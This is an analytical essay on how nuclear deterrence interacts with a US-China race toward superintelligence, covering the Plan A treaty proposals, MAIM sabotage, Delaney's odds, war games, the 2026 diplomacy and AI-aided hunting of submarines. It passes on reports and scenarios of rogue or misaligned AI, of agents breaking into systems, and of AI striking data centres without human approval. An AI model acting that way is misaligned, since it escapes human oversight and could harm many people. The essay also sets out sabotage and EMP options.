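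Critics doubt that China will see things this way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and expresses uncertainty about whether such a lead would bring across-the-board dominance, or whether China would recognise the danger if it did. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer less capable AI under their own control to a consortium that constrains their military development. The approach also faces opposition in the United States, where Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject it entirely in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

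### Giving the missiles to an aligned AI

Around 2040, when researchers are very certain that their AI systems are fully aligned, governments hand those systems what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer". The American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them if somebody attempts a coup and tries to fire them for no reason. Superintelligence comes only after this handover.

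Deterrence depends on what the AI would do after a real attack, which is a harder question than whether it would launch for no reason. If it would retaliate, deterrence would continue with a steadier decision-maker in control of the weapons. If it would refuse, on the grounds that killing millions of people in revenge helps nobody, the country would have no deterrent. That country would be safe only if every other nuclear power had also given control of its missiles to an equally reluctant AI.

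The answer could differ from country to country. Astral Codex Ten predicts that each country with AI will either give its systems its own values or let companies and individuals choose. The Consensus-1 treaty in *AI 2027* avoids this problem by giving both countries the same AI and replacing their chips in stages. A safe handover in Plan A would need a similar arrangement for all nine arsenals, including those of countries without their own advanced AI.

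### Destroying data centres if the deal fails

The computing power that accumulates under Plan A would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous, and Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates by how much. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By Plan A's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so it would be 25 times faster by 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

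A one-week lead could then leave only one country with superintelligence. That country would also have billions of robots ready to build whatever the superintelligence designed. Aschenbrenner conceded that having to build robots first might delay new weapons by a few years, but in Plan A the robots already exist when the race begins.

The plan's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", a deliberate reference to nuclear mutual assured destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If either country detects that the other has broken the deal, it can stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

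Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that this should happen in a "relatively bloodless way", with economic damage but a limited chance of a third world war. The data centres' locations presumably help, since an American president has less reason to consider a nuclear response to an attack on machines in Mongolia than to an attack on Nevada. Kokotajlo wants the major powers to be able to destroy the data centres, because otherwise they would have little leverage over one another. He would probably deny that ability to North Korea.

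Forethought warns that a cheating country could be ready to disrupt its rival's military operations and fly in troops to defend its data centres. This scenario may depend partly on nuclear deterrence, since the fear of escalation would give both sides a reason to keep the battle small. But the same fear might persuade the rival not to attack at all.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Forethought is most concerned about whether a government would really destroy the other side's data centres. Plan A requires China to be willing to destroy American data centres. But if fear of retaliation works as it does between nuclear powers, China would not do so, because the United States would destroy China's in return.

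A closer nuclear parallel is the American commitment during the Cold War to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Keeping that promise could have led to the destruction of American cities, and European governments worried for decades that no president would keep it.

The cheating country could rebuild quickly if it lost only its data centres, so its rival would also have to destroy its chip factories and robots. Forethought estimates that the total loss would be the vast majority of the physical economy. Mutual destruction would also reduce China's computing power from about half of the United States' to about a tenth, because each country keeps some computing power in storage, beyond the reach of the scheme, and most of it is American.

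The evidence might also be unclear, because experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an example from the AI Futures Project's scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that can keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve, American regulators want a ban, and the president and Xi Jinping "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

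The same critic expects governments to fear that a rival might destroy their data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might do so, for example, if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. Replying to the critique, an AI Futures Project author says that transparency and the mutual threat would significantly improve on the status quo even without formal procedures, and invites suggestions for better procedures.

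In 2040 a government that took two days to decide would probably be too late. Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. This would make the threat much more believable, but it would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm, as people have done several times with early-warning systems for nuclear attack.

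Kokotajlo accepts that governments might be "too chicken" to act. He told Rodriguez and Cox that if the United States pushed ahead with a project that looked probably safe, other countries might hope for the best. If they thought it was about to conquer the world, he expects them to destroy the chips. This is a fair argument for preferring Plan A to an unrestrained race. It also means the threat deters only projects that frighten other governments enough. Kokotajlo says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

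Forethought would start with a different version of the plan that bans new computing hardware and lets software improve slowly. If that deal broke down, countries would first have to build more chips, so the race would start more slowly and governments would have more time to negotiate. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that this was a very reasonable alternative. He still prefers to expand hardware, partly because governments can destroy a data centre but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm.

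### Bombing a nuclear-armed state

Putting data centres in Mongolia and Canada does not help if a country has a secret one at home. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues for dismantling the whole advanced chip industry, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The commenter thinks there is a more than 70% chance that spies would then find any secret project, and that other countries would very likely bomb it. Another reader replies that the United States and China could each gain power by cheating, even if both believed AI was dangerous.

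In a March 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. He also wanted nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce the ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares propose a treaty based on the same reasoning. Anyone with more computing power than about eight of the best chips of 2024 would have to accept monitoring. As a last resort, countries would bomb an illegal data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

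Whether bombing the data centre makes sense depends on how dangerous it is. Suppose bombing it carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill two billion people, an expected loss of 200 million lives. If the data centre would otherwise have a 50% chance of causing human extinction, the expected loss from leaving it alone is four billion lives, and bombing is clearly better. If that chance is 1%, the expected loss from leaving it alone is about 80 million lives, and bombing is worse.

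The main objection is that the threat isn't credible. A nuclear-armed government that builds the data centre anyway presumably thinks the risk is closer to 1% than to 50%. It may suspect that other governments privately agree and will back down when it threatens to retaliate. If they do, the treaty collapses, but if they don't, the mistaken belief on each side that the other is bluffing may lead to nuclear war.

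But the threat of nuclear retaliation isn't very credible either. A country that had one data centre hit by an air strike would have to decide whether to start a nuclear war that would probably destroy its own cities. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons in 2025 after India hit its air and missile bases. Yudkowsky also wanted governments to state their priorities openly in advance, which would make a country less likely to test them by mistake.

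This reply is reasonable, though a government might value a data centre it expected to bring world supremacy far more than an air base. The threat would be most believable if nearly every government already feared superintelligence, but then few would want to build the data centre. It may take a disaster to frighten them that much. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he and his colleagues have run about 100 war games. In quite a few, the United States and China agreed to shut down AI, but usually after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue.

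## How trailing nuclear powers react in the scenarios

A trailing power is a state that is behind in AI and expects to fall further behind. If it has nuclear weapons, its threats are most convincing early in the race, while nobody doubts that its missiles work. Forecasts in which one country ends up dominant have to explain why the trailing power did not use its threats then, and their explanations are the first point on which they differ.

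Aschenbrenner expects China to accept an American offer once it sees that it can't win, though he worries about last-ditch sabotage. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues), China steals, bargains and hints at war, but never attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance before it succeeds.

### Theft comes first

In *AI 2027*, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its best models are six months behind OpenBrain's. Some Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, which makes most of the chips for American AI. Chinese intelligence agencies prepare to steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, but they think they may succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China has to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better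 one that it may be unable to steal.

In AI 2027, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2 from OpenBrain. An AI monitoring OpenBrain's network notices the transfer, and the US President responds by authorising cyberattacks on China's DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to a site with no outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan, but the crisis goes no further.

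Stealing model weights suits a trailing power well because it narrows the gap without killing anyone. But the thief still needs chips to run them, and by August DeepCent is advancing at only half OpenBrain's pace. American wiretaps then expose the last Chinese spy. Doves in Beijing suggest stealing weights again, perhaps by physically getting into a data centre. Hawks want to move against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80% of American AI chips.

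Moving against Taiwan quickly becomes less useful to China. In the scenario, the world's stock of AI chips roughly doubles every year. If every new American chip came from Taiwan, a blockade in mid-2026 would leave the United States with about 35% of the chips it would otherwise have in December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the race ending. A blockade in August 2027 would leave it with about 79%. By the time Chinese leaders are frightened enough to risk a war over chips, American data centres are already running most of the chips they would have in December 2027.

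In the story, only the leading power, the United States, draws up a plan to bomb data centres. The Pentagon does so in August, as a last resort. In October, people at OpenBrain who oppose a slowdown argue that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down, unless the government sabotaged DeepCent, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both options "extreme and unlikely".

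### Concessions in one ending, threats in the other

In the race ending, China's leader offers concessions in November 2027, partly because Chinese safety researchers have persuaded him that China's AI may be misaligned. Most Americans want to negotiate, but the President refuses. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention no Chinese nuclear threat at this point or later in the ending, although China's leader has several hundred nuclear warheads and thinks his government may fall.

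China's leader in "AI 2027" might have good reasons not to make a nuclear threat. A threat could strengthen the Americans who say that only winning the AI race will make them safe. It would also lack credibility, since he would be risking Chinese cities to stop a company from training a model. But "AI 2027" gives no reasons for his restraint, and it is hard to believe that such a desperate leader would never even hint at using nuclear weapons.

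In the slowdown ending, China considers war in December 2027 and is making vague nuclear threats by February 2028, although it has caught up with OpenBrain. China makes concessions when it is behind, but its prospects are worse in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, compared with about twice as much in August. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, so its expected decline matters more than its current position.

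China's threats appear only in Safer-3's list of strategies for American leaders, and the story includes no Chinese demand or deadline. A vague threat lets a government back down without embarrassment, so the President can ignore it. To stop the race, China would have to say what it wanted the United States to stop doing and convince the President that it would risk its own destruction if he refused.

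### Russia and the other nuclear powers

In AI 2027, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that Agent-4 may be misaligned. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. Those four states have about 5,300 of the world's 9,745 usable warheads, or 54%. Their demand has little visible effect. OpenBrain continues in the race ending, and AI 2027 attributes the slowdown in the other ending to public pressure and the fears of the committee overseeing OpenBrain.

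Covert propaganda from China and Russia may do more to slow American AI than their thousands of warheads. Bots from both countries have spent years trying to turn Americans against AI, and they add to the backlash after the leak. That backlash could tip the committee's 6–4 vote.

In February 2028 Russia voices resentment and hints at "strategic countermeasures". Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain what these are, and nothing comes of them. Yet Russia may have the strongest motive of any country to use its nuclear leverage early. It is too far behind to win the race and presumably has too few chips to make much use of stolen weights. It also has seven times as many usable warheads as China. An American system that could find Chinese submarines and shoot down Chinese missiles would worry Russia almost as much as China.

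Other nuclear-armed states have less reason or less ability to resist. Britain gets limited access to Agent-3 as an American ally. Some European leaders call for an AI project of their own but lack the technology. Pakistan and North Korea play no part in the story.

### The case for expecting sabotage

In *AI 2027*, sabotage slows both AI projects but never makes either government stop. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would make governments stop. A state racing for superintelligence endangers every country if it loses control of its AI, and can threaten its rivals' survival if it keeps control. So rivals have a reason to stop the project even if they can't predict whether the AI will obey its makers.

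Hendrycks and colleagues also think sabotage is relatively easy. A rival could secretly degrade a training run or physically attack a data centre. A government that expected this would not dare to bid for dominance, just as fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from attacking each other. In March 2025 they wrote that this form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), "already describes the strategic picture" for the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they want governments to communicate clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

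How much a trailing power should risk depends on what it stands to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader can overpower its rivals in most ways but can't prevent nuclear retaliation, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can prevent retaliation too. A trailing power would keep its deterrent under subnuclear dominance, but it would need to act before a strategic monopoly made its missiles useless. It might not know which to expect, because the same AI research could lead to either.

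Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people have contemplated preventive attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases are poor evidence that a weaker state would carry out such an attack. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The United States was far stronger than China, which could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, whereas a trailing power in the AI race would have to attack a stronger country that has about 1,770 deployed warheads.

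### Three claims and their odds

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the claims before it are true. He collects the strongest reasons on each side from Hendrycks and colleagues, their critics, and Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to those critics.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
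|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow fast once AI does AI research | Even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence |
| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust a dominant United States to respect its sovereignty | China would fear escalation |
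| The United States then backs down | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | The United States might think China was bluffing |

Multiplying Delaney's three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that China expects to lose its power, causes a six-month delay, and the United States backs down. The other 75% includes outcomes with very different dangers. On Delaney's figures, there is a 30% chance that China never expects to lose its power, and a 28% chance that it does but fails to cause the delay. In the remaining 17%, China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down, leaving two nuclear-armed states in an open fight over AI. Delaney doesn't estimate how often such a fight would become a nuclear war.

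The result is sensitive to small changes. If each claim were 80% likely, the combined probability would be 51%, and at 50% each, it would be about 13%. Delaney also notes that the claims affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back, and an American government that expects to give in may decide not to race at all.

Six months is a long delay to cause by hacking alone. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks at their most effective slow DeepCent's progress by 40%, and at that rate it would take 15 months to set DeepCent back by six. A trailing power would usually be worse at hacking than the leader. Delaney suggests that China could make up for this by planting malicious code in American models, or by claiming to have done so, because the US armed forces could not then trust those models with weapons.

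### Acting before the missiles lose their value

Nuclear weapons make sabotage less necessary for a trailing power, but also safer. Delaney doubts that China will fear a loss of power, mainly because its missiles would probably still work. China can cut its command systems off from outside networks, and an attack on its missile launchers by tiny drones would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads. Chinese leaders who believe this have little reason to attack American data centres. China has the most reason to sabotage American AI if its leaders think their arsenal is safe now but won't be for long, because their missiles would still deter the United States from hitting back too hard.

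China would have to time this well. Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would give it time to notice, helped by good espionage and poor security at American companies. A much faster one might surprise it, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead. He adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Even accurate reports from spies might therefore not alarm China's leaders.

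China may also prefer copying models to sabotage, since if it can steal them late in the race, it may expect to stay close enough to the leader to be safe. This fits China's behaviour in *AI 2027* until August 2027, when it loses its last spy. After that, the same reasoning would favour sabotage, but in the race ending China offers concessions instead.

Critics of MAIM object that AI has no clear red lines. A nuclear attack is an obvious event, but a company can add computing power so gradually that a rival never has an obvious moment to respond. Delaney records two replies. The first is that uncertainty can deter, as when Russian pilots don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down. The second is that China could start with minor attacks, which would show the United States what China objected to and leave time to negotiate.

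Starting small takes time, however. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI goes from outperforming people at AI research to superintelligence in four months. A government that spent a month on each step might not get past sabotage before it was too late. China would also have to overcome its history of issuing "final warnings" that led to very little. The President in *AI 2027* takes a big risk by ignoring China's vague threats, but that history gives him some reason to do so.

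### Using nuclear weapons against AI

Delaney lists what China might do, from the mildest action to the most extreme:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres.
2. Sabotage that nobody can trace to China, such as paying American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid.
5. Small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure.
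6. Nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would produce an electromagnetic pulse that destroys electronics across much of the country.

Delaney thinks the likelihood falls steeply towards the end of the list. The electromagnetic pulse is still worth taking seriously because it would use nuclear weapons against AI itself, rather than only to threaten cities. A few explosions might be enough, and the United States probably could not intercept every missile if China launched several. Delaney thinks the damage could set AI back by years. The attacker also would not need to find hidden data centres, since the pulse would affect any that were not hardened.

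If China launched a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse attack, American commanders would see nuclear missiles coming and could not be sure they would explode at high altitude. They would have minutes to decide whether a full attack had begun. Even if they waited, the pulse would cut off electricity to hospitals and water systems, and many people could die over the following months. The United States could still retaliate with its submarines, so the attack makes sense for China only if its leaders think they are about to lose everything anyway.

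A credible American promise might prevent that despair. The United States could instruct its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a system without that rule. Delaney doubts that anything the United States did beforehand could bind it once it was dominant, and he thinks it might not want to accept so strict a limit. He also points out that even a dominant United States would put its own cities at risk by attacking China if some Chinese warheads survived.

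Delaney separates the claim that MAIM will happen from the claim that it would be good, and people who disagree about the second claim want opposite policies. Those who favour MAIM would put data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that a worried rival could use hackers instead of missiles. Those who would prefer the United States to win would harden and disperse its data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Aschenbrenner's call for much tighter security fits the second approach. Tighter security makes theft harder, but it could push a desperate rival towards bombing.

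### What people do in games

No government has ever been in this position, so researchers run exercises in which players take the roles of governments or companies and make decisions as facilitators introduce new events.

In Intelligence Rising, players represent states, mainly the United States and China, and AI developers such as Alphabet and Baidu. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. They conclude that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial to preventing catastrophes, and that companies' interests are hard to align with national ones. These general patterns don't show how often trailing powers used or threatened to use nuclear weapons.

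Kokotajlo and colleagues ran roughly 25 tabletop exercises while developing *AI 2027* and have run many more since. In the games that ended with an AI shutdown, the leading power usually stopped because it feared a rogue superintelligence. In those cases, a threat from the trailing power had already failed to persuade it, or no one had made a threat yet. This supports the plot of *AI 2027*, but it isn't independent evidence because the exercises helped shape the plot.

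The research organisation RAND has run "hundreds" of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president, and recommended an American response. Each exercise combines an acute crisis with a sign of where AI is heading, according to a companion report on a scenario called Two Moonshots, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025).

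This format is useful for studying whether American officials would back down, Delaney's third claim. It is much less useful for studying whether China would attack, because the players choose American moves and the designers presumably choose China's.

Small samples are another problem. If one in five such crises led to nuclear war, there would still be a 41% chance that four runs all ended without one. Even 43 peaceful games would not rule out a true rate of about 7%, which would be a terrible risk with real weapons.

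More games would narrow that range but would not fix the more serious problem that players know nobody will die. Some may launch missiles out of curiosity, and others may hold back to avoid spoiling the game for everyone else. The facilitators also decide what AI can do, and the trailing power has more reason to panic if they let AI find submarines than if submarines stay hidden. A game can turn up options that nobody had considered, but its result partly reflects what its designers already believed about nuclear deterrence.

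### What governments did in 2026

Real governments have so far behaved more calmly than their counterparts in *AI 2027*. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November.

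Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls all AI "super intelligence", so the Super Intelligence Dialogue is not specifically about AI far beyond human ability, despite its name. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reproduces both governments' wording. The White House announced talks on the risks and benefits of "SI" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese version uses "AI" in both places. Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the deal was one part of an eight-point consensus, and the summit also produced a $30 billion tariff arrangement. The deal looks more like one item in a trade negotiation than a response to an emergency.

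The planned US-China channel is mainly for accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might trigger a warning. Similar incidents had already happened. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia had reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal. Triolo said both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they warn each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

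Such a channel could stop a government from mistaking a rogue AI for an enemy attack. It would do less to prevent a deliberate attack by a trailing power, although that power might use it to make a specific threat in private.

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were under way. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Later that month he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed, at a meeting in China, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. An unwritten promise would be a weak restraint if commanders came to rely on AI's recommendations under pressure. Kitsch Liao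 of the Atlantic Council told VOA that Chinese commanders could come to do so, because their armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries.

The United States is still competing. Trump said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, and his government restricts China's access to the best chips, though it licenses some sales. In *AI 2027*, the White House similarly prefers extending its lead to signing a treaty.

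China's behaviour fits several explanations. Its leaders may not expect superintelligence soon, or they may trust their missiles to protect them from it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. If China does believe this, then by Delaney's reasoning it would copy American AI rather than attack it. Successful theft and sabotage would also stay secret, so public diplomacy reveals only part of what either government is doing.

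In *AI 2027*, China makes no nuclear threats until 2028, after AI has taken over AI research. The absence of such threats in 2026 would fit both this scenario and the view that nuclear deterrence will simply hold, so it is too early to tell which is right.

The claim that MAIM was already in force by March 2025 looks weaker. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* and now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving", which would be surprising if American companies feared sabotage enough to give up the race. He warned that people would struggle to control AI a thousand times smarter than they are, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that no company has yet come close enough to superintelligence for China to act. A private warning from the Chinese government about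 a specific American project would be much better evidence of deterrence, but the public might not hear of it for years.

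## Could the disarming work, and in time?

The danger to a trailing power's missiles depends partly on engineering. The leading power would have to find the other side's submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage whatever it could reach, and intercept any missiles the other side still fired. It would have to do this before the other side adapted.

Govind Pimpale makes the fullest case that AI could allow such disarming, in a long blog post signed pimpale and a shorter article for AI Frontiers. The two texts count as one source because Pimpale wrote both, and neither assumes superintelligence. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours why they doubt that it would work. James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), also thinks AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation.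 All four argue from public information, but the performance of the best submarine sensors is secret.

### How complete a strike has to be

If an attacker has an independent 0.99 chance of destroying each of 600 warheads, six survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 0.2%. For a 90% chance of destroying all 600, the attacker needs a probability of 0.9^(1/600), or about 0.9998, per warhead, which is roughly one failure in 5,700 attempts.

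The table repeats the calculation with Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

| Warheads attacked | Number | Average survivors at 0.99 | Chance that none survives at 0.99 | Probability per warhead for a 90% chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, deployed | 34 | 0.3 | 71% | 0.997 |
| China, whole stockpile | 620 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.9998 |
| Russia, deployed | 1,796 | 18 | 1 in 70 million | 0.99994 |
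| Russia, whole stockpile | 4,400 | 44 | Practically zero | 0.99998 |

The assumption of independence is wrong for submarines, because all the warheads on a submarine survive or sink together. If the 600 warheads are on 15 submarines with 40 each, and the attacker has a 0.99 chance of destroying each submarine, the average number of surviving warheads is still six, but the chance of complete success rises from 0.2% to 86%. In the other 14% of cases, at least 40 warheads survive, so grouping also makes a failed strike much worse for the attacker. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

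Failures can also have a common cause, such as a bug in the targeting software. If one flaw ruins the whole attack 1% of the time and everything works otherwise, the attacker still destroys any given warhead with a probability of 0.99, but all 600 warheads survive when the attack fails. An attacker would therefore need to know whether failures would be independent or have a common cause.

Fearon doubts that an attacker could find out in advance whether a disarming strike would work. The strike would be a chain of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse in full, and simulations depend on the assumptions people put into them. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that reported, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The lack of rehearsal is a stronger objection for some steps than for others. A navy can practise finding its own submarines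 and can track foreign ones without firing at them, but it can't practise destroying an entire arsenal within minutes.

A less cautious government might accept that some enemy weapons would survive. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over how much that matters. Some people think that even 10% of Russia's weapons would devastate the United States, so destroying the other 90% gains little. Others see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. The second view, called damage limitation, has long been US policy. Engineering tests can't settle this dispute, but its answer determines how well the disarming technology would have to work.

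### Finding submarines

Submarines used to be easier to find. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States, and the US Navy had lined the passage with underwater microphones. Later it towed microphones behind ships and tapped Soviet cables. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, quoted by pimpale, said "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". The United States has probably lost that ability. A retired naval intelligence officer said in 2018 that it could not count on finding Chinese submarines in a crisis, even though they are noisier than Russian ones.

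Pimpale thinks AI could restore it by combining several weak signals:

- Ships can send out low-frequency sound and listen for the echo, which reveals even a silent submarine 50 to 100 km away.
- Radar satellites might see the wake that a submarine leaves on the surface.
- Laser satellites could detect a submarine down to about 200 metres, and China is working on 500.
- Magnetic detectors can pick up a steel hull.

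Most of the remaining work is signal processing, which suits AI, so he estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could have a working network in two to four years.

Each of these sensors has a physical limit. Active sonar reveals the searching ship's position. Wakes are faint if the submarine is deep and slow, clouds block lasers, and neither radar nor laser satellites can detect a submarine through sea ice. A magnetic signal weakens with the cube of the distance. In 2017 China developed a magnetic detector with a range of about 6 km, and doubling that range would take eight times the sensitivity. A slow submarine deep under the ice evades both radar and lasers, so adding sensors helps less than it would if they failed in different conditions.

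Pimpale also considers finding submarines by their neutrinos, particles that a reactor emits and no shielding can stop. Neutrinos hardly interact with anything, so one existing detector uses 50,000 tons of water. He is hopeful about a much smaller kind of detector, but the version that would matter most relies on quantum effects that may not work at all.

Winter-Levy expects defenders to make detection harder. They could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or sabotage sensors near their coasts. He cites Tom Stefanick, who studied these moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale replies that such studies don't account for an AI lead, which could put one side many years ahead of the other. An attacker can also wait for clear weather.

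Fearon passes on Andrew Lim's suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies could not follow. The attacker could still bombard a lake. By Pimpale's figures, a one-megaton depth charge destroys a submarine within about 3.6 km, so covering Lake Superior would take about 2,000 charges, but covering Lake Qinghai would take only about 100.

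A navy could settle much of this disagreement by trying to track its own missile submarines for a year while their crews hid however they liked. Pimpale's case would be very strong if an AI-run network kept track of every boat, even under ice, and Winter-Levy's would be if the network lost track of one every few weeks. The navy would keep the result secret, but outsiders might notice if it began moving warheads off its submarines.

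### A few thousand undersea drones

*AI 2027* gets around the range problem by sending drones close to the submarines, and guesses that the United States might need a few thousand. A motionless drone that can detect a submarine within r kilometres covers πr² square kilometres. The table shows how many drones it would take to cover a sea of 3.5 million square kilometres, about the size of the South China Sea. The examples are from pimpale. The totals ignore overlap between the circles, which would add about a fifth to the number of drones needed.

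| Detection range | Sensor with about this range | Drones needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km | Active sonar with a mile-long towed array | 450 |
| 20 km | | 2,800 |
| 6 km | China's 2017 magnetic detector | 31,000 |
| 5 km | | 45,000 |
| 300 m | Ordinary magnetic detector | 12 million |

A few thousand motionless drones would be enough only if each could detect a quiet submarine about 20 km away. That would be hard for a small drone, whose sensors sit close to its noisy engine. American submarines are harder still to find, because they can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Covering even ten million square miles would take about 21,000 drones with a detection range of 20 km.

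But the drones in *AI 2027* find submarines and then follow them, so they don't have to watch the whole sea at once. Suppose 3,000 drones, each able to detect a submarine within 5 km, move at 10 km an hour. They sweep about 7.2 million square kilometres a day, twice the area of the sea. If they search at random, the chance of missing a particular submarine is about 13% after one day and 0.2% after three. So the guess in the scenario is reasonable if a drone detects every submarine it passes and can keep up with it afterwards.

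Keeping up is the harder part. pimpale notes that diesel engines give drones range but are noisy. Small nuclear power sources might solve this, but could take a year or more to develop.

Following submarines from port would take far fewer drones. Assigning ten to each Chinese and Russian missile submarine would take 190. American attack submarines used to follow Soviet submarines this way. Staying with the submarine is difficult. If the drones have a 1% chance of losing it on any day, the chance that they are still following it after 150 days is 22%. Recent British patrols have reportedly lasted at least that long. Soviet crews also practised "delousing", which meant sailing past friendly warships or sensors to expose anything following them. Chinese and Russian submarines can do this easily because they patrol close to home.

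The drones would also need an order to attack. The radio frequencies that reach deep water carry so little information that a full launch order would take hours to send. The attacker could send a very short signal instead or set the attack time in advance, but it might be unable to call off a preset attack.

The most useful trial would have one group of drones follow a submarine for a full patrol while the submarine's crew tried to evade them, because following it for a week would not show that the drones could do so for five months.

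### Finding mobile launchers

Trucks are much easier to find than submarines. pimpale thinks a country could build the necessary radar satellites today without any AI lead. Commercial satellites can already image a moving truck, and the United States plans to launch the first of its own constellation in 2028.

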